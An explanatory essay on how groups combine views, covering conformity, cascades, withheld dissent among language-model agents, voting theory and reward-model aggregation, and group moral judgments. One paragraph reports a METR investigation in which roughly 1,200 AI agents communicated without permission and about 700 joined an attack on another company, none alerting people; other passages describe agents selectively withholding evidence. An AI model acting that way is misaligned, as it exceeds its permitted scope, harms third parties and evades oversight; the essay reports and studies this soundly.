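A secret ballot reveals preferences that members were hiding. It doesn't help a member whose arguments the others ignored, and it won't reveal dissent from a member who has privately come to agree with the majority.

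### Conformity and cascades

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in each student's group were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them on about a third of those trials, although about a quarter of the students never did. When students could write their answers down instead, they conformed much less, so much of the agreement had been spoken without being believed.

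Conformity also fell sharply when one other person disagreed with the majority. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

People can also bury what they know without feeling any pressure. In an *information cascade*, each person sensibly gives more weight to earlier choices than to their own evidence. Suppose ten committee members must choose between two candidates who seem equally good beforehand. Each member has read a different reference letter, which points to the better candidate 70% of the time, and they announce their choices in turn:

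1. The first member's letter favours B, so the first member announces B.
2. The second member's letter also favours B, so the second member announces B.
3. The third member's letter favours A. But the earlier choices reveal two letters for B, so B is still the better candidate with 70% probability, and the third member announces B.
4. The fourth member learns nothing from the third, who would have said B whatever the letter said. The fourth member therefore faces the same two letters for B and also announces B, as does everyone after.

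The committee chooses B unanimously, even if the other eight letters all favour A. The announcements reveal only two letters, which put the odds in favour of B at 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. An outsider who took the ten announcements as independent evidence would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1.

If members follow their own letters whenever the earlier evidence is evenly balanced, such a committee picks the better candidate about 84% of the time. A majority vote by nine of its members, taken before anyone spoke, would be right 90% of the time. Reading the letters aloud would also prevent the cascade, because later members would know what the earlier ones had seen.

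### A threshold for recovering from a wrong majority

Chand Sahil Mansuri and colleagues combine silence and private change of mind in one model, in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They designed it for AI agents choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement. In every round, it sees some of the others' latest statements and follows these rules:

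- If the majority shares its belief, the agent states that belief.
- If the majority disagrees, the agent repeats the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. An agent that does so also adopts the answer privately with probability *a*, the internalisation rate.
- An agent that states its own belief may then reconsider it. The chance of this is proportional to the share of visible statements that disagree, and it reaches ρ when all of them do. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability *r*.

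The net correction rate, *g* = ρ(2*r* − 1), measures how far reconsideration favours the right answer. If agents always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them (ρ = 1), and 80% of reconsiderations end at the right answer (*r* = 0.8), *g* is 0.6.

Suppose that in a huge group almost everyone is wrong and only 100 agents are right. With *c* = 0.5, half of the 100 repeat the majority's answer, and with *a* = 0.5, 25 of these adopt it as their own. The other 50 state the right answer. They all reconsider because they see only disagreement, and ten switch to the wrong answer. But they also persuade 40 agents who were wrong. Ignoring a delay of one round, the correct minority grows to 100 − 25 − 10 + 40 = 105, and it will keep growing. If *a* is 0.9 instead, 45 of the agents who repeated the majority's answer adopt it, so the minority shrinks to 85 and eventually dies out.

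In general, a correct minority grows when the gains from speaking exceed the losses from silence:

(1 − *c*)*g* > *ca*.

Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

*c** = *g* / (*g* + *a*).

With *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Raising *a* to 0.9 lowers it to 0.40.

Below the threshold, even a tiny correct minority can eventually win over the group. Above it, the group can reach the right answer only if enough agents start out right. A group that already agrees on the right answer will keep it as long as *g* is positive, but a group that agrees on the wrong answer stays wrong. Silence alone doesn't cause this. The threshold approaches 100% as *a* approaches zero, because an agent that has hidden its view but not lost it can still speak in a later round.

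The threshold doesn't depend on how many others each agent sees, as long as it sees at least three. If each agent sees only one other, there is no threshold, because an agent that sees a correct statement sees no wrong ones that could outvote it. In a dense network, several wrong statements can outvote a correct one.

### Tests on nine language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model's predictions on nine language models, mainly with hidden-profile tasks in which panels of five agents chose the stronger of two job candidates. The researchers controlled the share of agents that started out right by giving between zero and three of them enough private evidence to choose correctly alone.

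In each of three rounds, each agent stated a recommendation and could disclose one of its notes. Each agent was also asked separately for its own answer and told that nobody on the panel would see it. The gain from discussion was the final majority's accuracy minus the majority's accuracy before discussion.

One set of agents was told to be honest even if everyone else disagreed, and another received no special instruction. A third was told to defer to the emerging consensus unless certain that the consensus was wrong, and was also told that its evaluation would depend partly on team cohesion. The more an instruction favoured agreement, the more often agents withheld dissent. A team also gained less from discussion the further its withholding rate rose above its own threshold. This pattern held on HiddenBench and on a test of medical diagnosis, but it was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents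 had to combine facts from several documents.

Agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option, and most on the medical test, where even the crucial clue looks weak compared with the shared case description. Giving agents stronger grounds for objecting may therefore help as much as telling them to be honest.

To check whether withholding dissent causes the loss, the researchers controlled the public answers of four of the models. When every agent had to repeat the visible majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. When the software published every agent's private answer, the gain rose for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other three models, which had little hidden dissent to reveal because their private and public answers already matched.

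Many current models reason at length before they answer. In six such models, turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting in one case, increased the gain from discussion but had no consistent effect on withholding. Models that reasoned were instead more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and less likely to move from a wrong answer to the right one. They also tended to disclose notes that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed to the stronger candidate. The older GPT-4o-mini more often brought enough evidence into the discussion, though it used that evidence less well.

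Reasoning often makes individual agents more accurate on ordinary tasks. The experiment didn't measure this benefit because it fixed how many agents started out right, so it doesn't show that teams should usually switch reasoning off. A team without reasoning might gain more from discussion and still finish with a worse answer.

The study counts an agent as withholding dissent whenever it moves from its earlier private answer to the majority's, even if new evidence changed its mind, so the count includes some sensible persuasion. In the reasoning models, the evidence shared with the group favoured the majority in most of these rounds. An agent that counted this evidence and switched was reasoning correctly from a misleading sample. Such a team needs its members to share more of their evidence, since encouraging them to speak their minds would only produce more votes for the wrong candidate.

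The mathematical model represents only opinions, not evidence. It correctly ranked the settings by how much they would gain from discussion, but underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. The extra recoveries came when agents disclosed private clues.

### What an agent's private answer reveals

An AI agent's "private" answer is another output of the model, produced under different instructions, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it shows what the model believes. The result also depends on how they ask for it. When an agent gave its public and private answers in the same reply, some apparent internalisation looked like withholding instead. Weaker models also changed their private answers in rounds without any dissent or new evidence, so some apparent changes of mind may be mostly noise.

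In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined the models' internals. They first tried to read an agent's preferred answer directly, but this failed. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer, the method ranked an agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

Ni and Zou then looked for a step that an agent needs but never states. For example, an agent might be asked to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. It answers "Madrid", and then three scripted peers all say "Rome". Nobody mentions Spain. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model's internal state was close to producing. They measured how often the unstated step, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 word fragments, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated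 entity.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Excess for the unstated step among agents that gave in | Same, with the agent's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 25 points |

Agents that said "Rome" therefore often still represented Spain. But a model can work out Spain from the question alone, and these agents also represented the step behind their peers' answer. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but say the term refers to a represented premise, not a belief. When Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for the original step, agents running on the two Qwen models returned to their first answer, but those running on Gemma did not.

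Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer also made it conform 89% of the time, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. Keeping each agent's first answer in the transcript might be an easy way to protect dissent, although it could protect mistakes just as well.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, although many noted that it was outside their task. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. They also found three to six that considered alerting people, but none that did.

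### Genuine and assigned dissent

Disagreement can help a group of people even when none of them is right. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. For most groups, this was a hidden profile. The researchers first asked each student which candidate they preferred, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

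| Before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had the complete files | 19 | 100% |

The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant, but the discussions suggest how dissent could help even when the dissenter is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. As they compared their favourites more thoroughly, they talked more about the candidate nobody had chosen. It made no difference to success whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

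Groups with a member who favoured the best candidate may have done better partly because that member was a better judge. The researchers could not randomly assign who favoured that candidate, and the people who did had seen the candidate's strengths despite a misleading file.

This result also helps explain why disagreement seemed useless in Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the information sheets produced the intended pattern of preferences in at most 15 of the 57 groups, so many groups that were supposed to disagree may not have done so.

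Assigning someone to disagree is easier than finding a sincere dissenter, but it may work less well. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that separates sincerity from the quality of the arguments. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, a third argued for a high amount, using the same arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role the experimenter had requested.

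In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report an earlier comparison in which devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In their own experiment, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, a sincere minority worked better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's real opinion was unknown, matched the assigned view or opposed it. The advocate was less effective even when arguing a view they really held, so the problem may be that people know the advocate is playing a role.

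These experiments measured individual thinking, though. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which using a devil's advocate improved group decisions, but they note that the gain could come from the structure this gives a discussion. Assigned dissent had similarly mixed results in Greitemeyer's groups and on HiddenBench.

### AI that speaks for a minority

An AI assistant can object without risking its career, which helps when a junior member disagrees with senior colleagues. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment with 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Counterarguments from an AI made the atmosphere more flexible, and all participants became more satisfied with the process and the outcome, especially those in the minority.

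Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a more direct form of help with 96 people in 24 groups of the same kind. In one condition, the AI posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In another, the junior member could also send it a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. Because the AI was already posting objections, the seniors could not tell which ones came from their colleague. An anonymous suggestion box gives less protection because it reveals that somebody in the group disagrees, and in a group of four it may be easy to guess who.

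The AI's own counterarguments again improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The private channel increased the juniors' participation, but they felt less safe expressing themselves and were less satisfied. Lee and colleagues had expected the opposite. They warn that such systems can hide human dissent or lead others to discount it. If the group dismisses a junior member's point as a machine's objection, the junior cannot defend it openly without revealing that it was theirs.

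That could also weaken the point itself. In the pilot experiment, a member who favoured the right candidate helped by keeping that candidate under discussion. An occasional paraphrase can introduce an argument, but it is a poor substitute for a person who answers objections. The study was designed to measure safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, so we can't tell from it whether speaking through an AI leads to better decisions.

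### What wrong dissent costs

Hidden profiles favor dissenters because the initial majority is nearly always wrong. Suppose instead that a committee's majority is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and that one member opposes it every time. If the objections overturn 40% of the wrong majorities and 10% of the right ones, they correct eight decisions and spoil eight, so the committee has spent time arguing without getting more decisions right. If the majority were right only half the time, the same objections would correct 20 decisions and spoil five.

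Mansuri and colleagues' model has a similar limit. If reconsideration leads to the wrong answer more often than the right one, *g* is negative, and a wrong majority cannot recover even if nobody withholds dissent. Honest dissent can then also undo a correct consensus. With *g* = −0.3 and *a* = 0.5, a group that agrees on the right answer is stable only if its members withhold dissent more than 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, of the time. Below that rate, any wrong answer that arises gains more supporters than it loses.

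This can happen with real models. On MuSiQue, the estimated net correction rate was negative in every setting. Discussion still improved the teams' answers, probably because the documents agents disclosed stayed visible and the wrong answers were split among many alternatives. Asking dissenters for evidence as well as an opinion is therefore a sensible precaution, because the group can check the evidence even if the dissenter's conclusion is wrong.

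Dissent also has drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure. The groups that disagreed about the pilot took about 70% longer, or eleven more minutes, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that lasting disagreement can make real teams less cohesive and their members less committed. A better chance of noticing a mistake is worth the extra minutes when the decision matters, but may not be for a routine choice on which the majority is usually right. When a minority differs in its values, nobody can count how many decisions its dissent saved or spoiled, because there is no answer key to check them against.

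## Why combining values differs from combining evidence

Averaging people's guesses can bring a group closer to the truth. In the earlier example, where two people guessed 80 and 140 and the truth was 100, averaging cut the mean squared error by 900, the variance of their guesses.

Now suppose the same two people are deciding how many thousands a university should spend on childcare, and one wants 80 while the other wants 140. If they settle on 110, each is 30 away from what they wanted, so the average squared distance is 900. Any other figure would make it larger. The variance that measured the gain from averaging guesses now measures the dissatisfaction that remains even with the best compromise. The compromise may still be worth having, but it doesn't correct a mistake by either person.

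Many disagreements involve both evidence and values. People who dispute whether an AI assistant should answer questions about dangerous drug doses may disagree about how often such answers lead to harm, which evidence could settle. They may also disagree about how much harm is worth accepting to protect people's freedom to know. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods of training language models on human feedback treat all such disagreements as noise around one correct answer.

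### If moral views are evidence

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, may reply that disagreements about values are also disagreements about facts. On this view, someone who says that slavery is wrong is making a factual claim rather than reporting a taste. People's moral judgments are then evidence about a moral truth, and pooling them can cancel errors, as in the jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a related view, that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach the truth about matters that bear on public decisions.

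If moral realists are right, correlated errors are a problem for moral judgments too. A million people who learned their morals from one tradition might provide only as much information as very few independent judgments (two, if the correlation between their errors is 0.5). A small group with a different history could add more information than another million people from the same tradition.

Under realism, counting everyone equally would also need a new justification, since some people may be better judges than others. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators and treating evaluators who have influenced one another as less than fully independent. We can weight forecasters by their past forecasts, but there is no accepted way to set weights for moral judgment,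 because nobody has a comparable record of moral questions with agreed answers.

Even if a group knew a moral truth, many of its choices could still depend on its members' preferences. If the truth is that everyone's interests count equally, the group must still find out what its members want and decide how to combine their wishes.

### How the rule can decide the outcome

Suppose 100 people are choosing how the assistant should handle questions about drug doses. It could answer fully (A), answer with warnings (B) or refuse (C). Of these people, 55 rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A.

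If the group compares the options in pairs, A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45. The group could instead use the Borda count. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

| Option | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer fully | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B: answer with warnings | 55 | 90 | 145 |
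| C: refuse | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins easily under the Borda count because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Majority comparison favours the option that more people prefer, and the Borda count favours the one with the highest average position. We can't tell from the votes which of these matters more.

The Borda count also lets an unpopular option affect which of the other options wins. If the 45 people instead ranked B first, A second and C last, A would have 155 points and B 145. A would now win, although nobody had changed which of A and B they preferred.

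The economist Eric Maskin defends this feature in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), using the same pattern of votes. He argues that people who rank C between B and A probably care more about the difference between B and A than people who rank C below both. If a person's ratings of the three options are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap between B and A is 0.5 when C lies between them and 0.25 when it doesn't. Rankings therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, at least when we know nothing else about the options.

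People can exploit this by lying. Even if the 45 prefer A to C, they can rank A last to help B win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied to such complaints that he intended his scheme for honest people.

With other votes, the results can differ even more. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner.

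### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy five modest-looking conditions at once. The table gives the conditions in plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Condition | What it requires | What relaxing it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any preferences | The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings | Majority comparison, if people's preferences follow a suitable pattern |
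| Consistent ranking | The group's preferences must never go round in a circle | Majority comparison with occasional circles, or, if only ties may be inconsistent, rule by a group whose members each have a veto |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too | Individual rights that can override a unanimous preference |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences may always prevail | Rule by one person |
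| Independence | The group's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how people rank X against Y | The Borda count and other rules that use the whole ranking |

Comparing options in pairs by majority vote breaks the consistency condition if three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another.

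Such circles cannot arise if the number of voters is odd and preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a common scale, such as how cautious the assistant is, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Majority comparison then gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. Arrow's theorem means that no rule can satisfy the other four conditions for every set of rankings people might have, but a rule can still satisfy them for some sets, such as these.

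A group can also avoid the impossibility by asking people for more than a ranking. If an odd number of people grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", the group can rank the options by their median grades, and this rule satisfies versions of all five conditions. But people must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" is another's "excellent", a similar impossibility returns. Numerical measures of how strongly people feel also help only if they can be compared between people.

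### When a group accepts the reasons but rejects the conclusion

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but a group that writes rules for an AI system also has to agree on the reasons behind those rules. Suppose the group adopts the rule "refuse if the request is risky and the risk outweighs the user's freedom", and three people apply it to a request.

| | Is the request risky? | Would such a risk outweigh the user's freedom? | Should the assistant refuse? |
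|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but most people accept each of the two conditions for refusing, and most also reject refusing. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Whoever chooses whether the group votes on the reasons or on the conclusion therefore determines what the assistant does.

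List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgments and treat all people alike and all propositions alike. No such procedure can guarantee that the group takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its positions. The result applies to any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

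A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It could let a chairperson decide when the majorities conflict, which treats people unequally. It could instead vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows from them, so the assistant would refuse. This treats the propositions unequally, but the user gets a refusal with reasons that majorities support.

Voting on the reasons can also produce a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe three employees who will give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But each condition wins by two votes to one, so the group would give up the rise if it voted on the conditions separately.

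The group could instead require a larger majority. With three propositions, it avoids contradictions by accepting only those that more than two thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, the accepted propositions are too. In the example, this rule would require unanimity, and the group would reach no decision about the request.

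The dilemma can also arise for purely factual questions, such as whether a contract existed and whether somebody broke it. For those questions, people can ask which procedure gives the correct answer more often. But when people disagree about values, they may disagree about the procedure for the same reasons they disagree about the answer.

### How training on human comparisons becomes a vote

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose the better of two responses, and the developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score, to these choices. If *r* stands for the score, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer response X to response Y with probability

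1 / [1 + e^−(*r*_X − *r*_Y)].

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The reward model is usually trained without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if people with different preferences supply the data, the scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the alternatives. The best-fitting scores make every response's predicted average match its actual average. A higher score always gives a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

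Suppose the 100 people in the example compare all three pairs equally often. The last column gives the best-fitting scores, with A's score set to zero.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer fully | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B: answer with warnings | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.5 |
| C: refuse | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −1.0 |

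These scores predict that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. The training would favour B even though nobody had decided that the Borda count was the right rule.

Small technical choices can reverse the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace conflicting answers about a pair of responses with the majority's choice. Training then favours the response that wins the most majority comparisons, which is A. The outcome also depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A would have won by 55% to 45%. A would also come first if the sample contained nine near-identical versions of it, because B would lose to each one. Language models produce many such paraphrases, so a response's score can depend on how often the model rephrases it.

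The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models must generalize to responses that nobody has compared, so their scores for different responses depend on one another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can break even the unanimity condition, so that one response scores lower than another even though every annotator prefers it.

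Although the Borda count helped the 45 people in the example, it doesn't generally protect minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises US school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning them would benefit users by 1.2 units on average, but in 80% of comparisons, users would choose the answer that leaves them out. They prove that no method can always recover average benefits from such comparisons, however many it has, because people report which response they prefer but not by how much.

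Collecting more than one comparison from each person would help. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly divided, with strong preferences on both sides. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is.

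Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule openly instead of letting the training method determine it. For example, several people could rank the same responses, and a published rule could combine their rankings before training begins. Developers could also train a model to predict how different people would rate each response, and use its predictions to simulate a vote by a representative sample of the population. Conitzer and colleagues expect such methods to be fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that developers can get different voting rules by changing the formula that training minimises.

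An explicit rule for combining values can still be a bad one, and simulated voters may misrepresent the people they stand for. But every training method favours some kinds of response over others, even when the rule is unstated, and leaving it unstated makes it harder for the people who lose out to see why and to object.

### Four ways to treat a minority

Suppose that on each of ten disputed topics, the same 60% of a town wants its public AI assistant to be permissive and the other 40% wants it to be cautious.

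**Majority rule** makes the assistant permissive on all ten. Maskin cites a strong argument for this method when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds positively to support, meaning that an extra vote never hurts an option and breaks a tie in its favour. But majority rule ignores how much each side cares, and the same people can lose every time.

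**Proportional representation** would give the minority influence in proportion to its size, so it might decide four of the ten topics, and no large group would lose on all of them. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that choose several responses, which the assistant could present together. This works when a user can consider more than one view, but some decisions can't be divided. An assistant that refused the same request 40% of the time would be proportional but arbitrary. A representative panel that decides by majority doesn't solve this either, because it would outvote the 40% minority.

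**Protected rights** take some matters out of the vote. The town might decide that the assistant must never reveal a resident's medical records, whatever the majority wants. Such a right protects even one person who disagrees with everyone else, and nobody has to measure how strongly that person feels. However, somebody must first decide what the rights are, which raises the same problem of combining people's values.

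Rights can also conflict with unanimous wishes, as the economist Amartya Sen showed. Suppose there is one copy of a violent novel. Pia would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have Leo read it. Leo would most like Pia to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If Pia has the right to decide whether she reads it, nobody reading it ranks above Pia reading it. If Leo has the same right over his own reading, Leo reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Pia reading it to Leo reading it, so every outcome ranks below another.

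**Several systems** could let each group have the assistant it wants. In the childcare example, two separate budgets of 80 and 140 would reduce the average squared distance from 900 to zero. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up to eat at different restaurants. But separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with each other, and some decisions apply to everyone. A permissive assistant may also help its user harm somebody who chose the cautious one. Halpern and colleagues note that giving every individual a personal system may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

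A town could combine these approaches by protecting a few rights, letting each resident choose their assistant's tone, and holding votes on rules that affect other people. It would still have to decide which matters belong in which category, and a group that expects to lose votes has a reason to want more matters protected as rights.

### What closer connection could change

Linking people more closely can remove disagreements that arise because they know different facts. If Dana has evidence that the request is risky and shares it with Fay, Fay will accept both conditions and support refusing. The majority views on the conditions and on refusing are then consistent, and nobody's values have changed.

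Discussion can also help people who continue to disagree. If it shows them that they all care mainly about how cautious the assistant is, their preferences may become single-peaked, and majority comparisons will then rank the options consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. List (2002) proves a similar result for the discursive dilemma in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Majority judgments are consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.

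A group won't learn how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, or what a majority owes a minority, by connecting its members more closely. Closer connection could even make aggregation harder, because people who know how others will vote can adjust their own votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people's honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person knows the other ratings, they can report 0 and pull the average down to 4. The median is 6 either way, so a group whose members can see each other's ratings has a reason to use the median.

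Influence can also make a group's votes consistent by removing somebody's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the example of Zelig, a complete conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. On a committee of three, Zelig and one neighbour always have the same ranking, so majority votes can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But Zelig's vote no longer expresses a view of his own. An AI assistant that nudged two members towards the same ranking could have the same effect.

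Whether a change of preference counts as agreement therefore depends on how it came about. It is reasonable to say that people agree if they changed their minds because of facts or arguments they can explain, and would still hold the new view in private. People who gave up on a demand because they expected to lose, or who absorbed an assistant's wording, have only stopped objecting.

Some of this can be tested. A group can ask its members for their views privately before and after a discussion, and again a few weeks later. It can also tell them how an AI system shaped the discussion and ask whether they stand by the result. Researchers can give similar groups equally accurate summaries that emphasise different points. If the groups reach opposite conclusions, the person or AI system that wrote the summaries had a large influence on the apparent agreement within each group. A view that passes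 these tests can still be wrong, and people who still disagree afterwards may understand one another perfectly well.

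## Experiments in settling values and AI goals collectively

People who discuss a political question with others of similar leanings tend to come away with more extreme views, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

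More structured discussion can avoid this. In a *deliberative poll*, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. Participants give their opinions in private questionnaires before and after. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 such polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to polarise, for members' views to become more alike, or for groups to move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the varied membership, the briefing or the moderators made the difference.

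Groups with varied opinions can become more or less extreme when they debate without a moderator. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked crowds at live events in two countries to rate the acceptability of controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10. Groups of three then had two minutes per case to agree on a rating. The members' average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%, and the shifts towards moderation were larger.

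The person with the middle rating had the most influence on the group's rating, and groups agreed more often when that person was confident and the other two were not. The middle person's influence can moderate a group whose members start at 0, 5 and 10. But a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, so it becomes more extreme if it settles near 9.

### When groups judge moral dilemmas

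Psychologists often study moral judgment with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to benefit more people, for example by killing one person to save five. They call a judgment *utilitarian* if it accepts breaking the rule. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether discussion makes people more utilitarian.

Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, had 73 people in 16 groups judge such cases privately, then together, then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian than either set of private ones, so some members had apparently agreed to a verdict they didn't hold. If the discussion had persuaded them, the change should have lasted. Keshmirian suggests instead that being in a group temporarily eases the stress of approving harm, but this hypothesis was not preregistered.

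*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* also found that groups and individuals judge differently, and used a statistical model to look for the cause. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but the same weight to moral norms.

Other results point the other way. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of judgments were utilitarian when people answered intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated alone and 37.0% when they discussed the dilemma in a group. More than half of this drop came from deliberating alone. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Groups rated both options as more acceptable, and less morally required, than individuals had. This makes sense as a compromise, because someone who thinks an action is obligatory and someone who would rather avoid it may both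 accept "permissible". The groups also moved towards their majority's view, and this time the discussion did change people's later private judgments.

AI agents shifted more consistently. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated the acceptability of actions from 1 to 7, either alone or in a group of two or three copies that held six rounds of discussion. When the action harmed someone directly, all six models rated it more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

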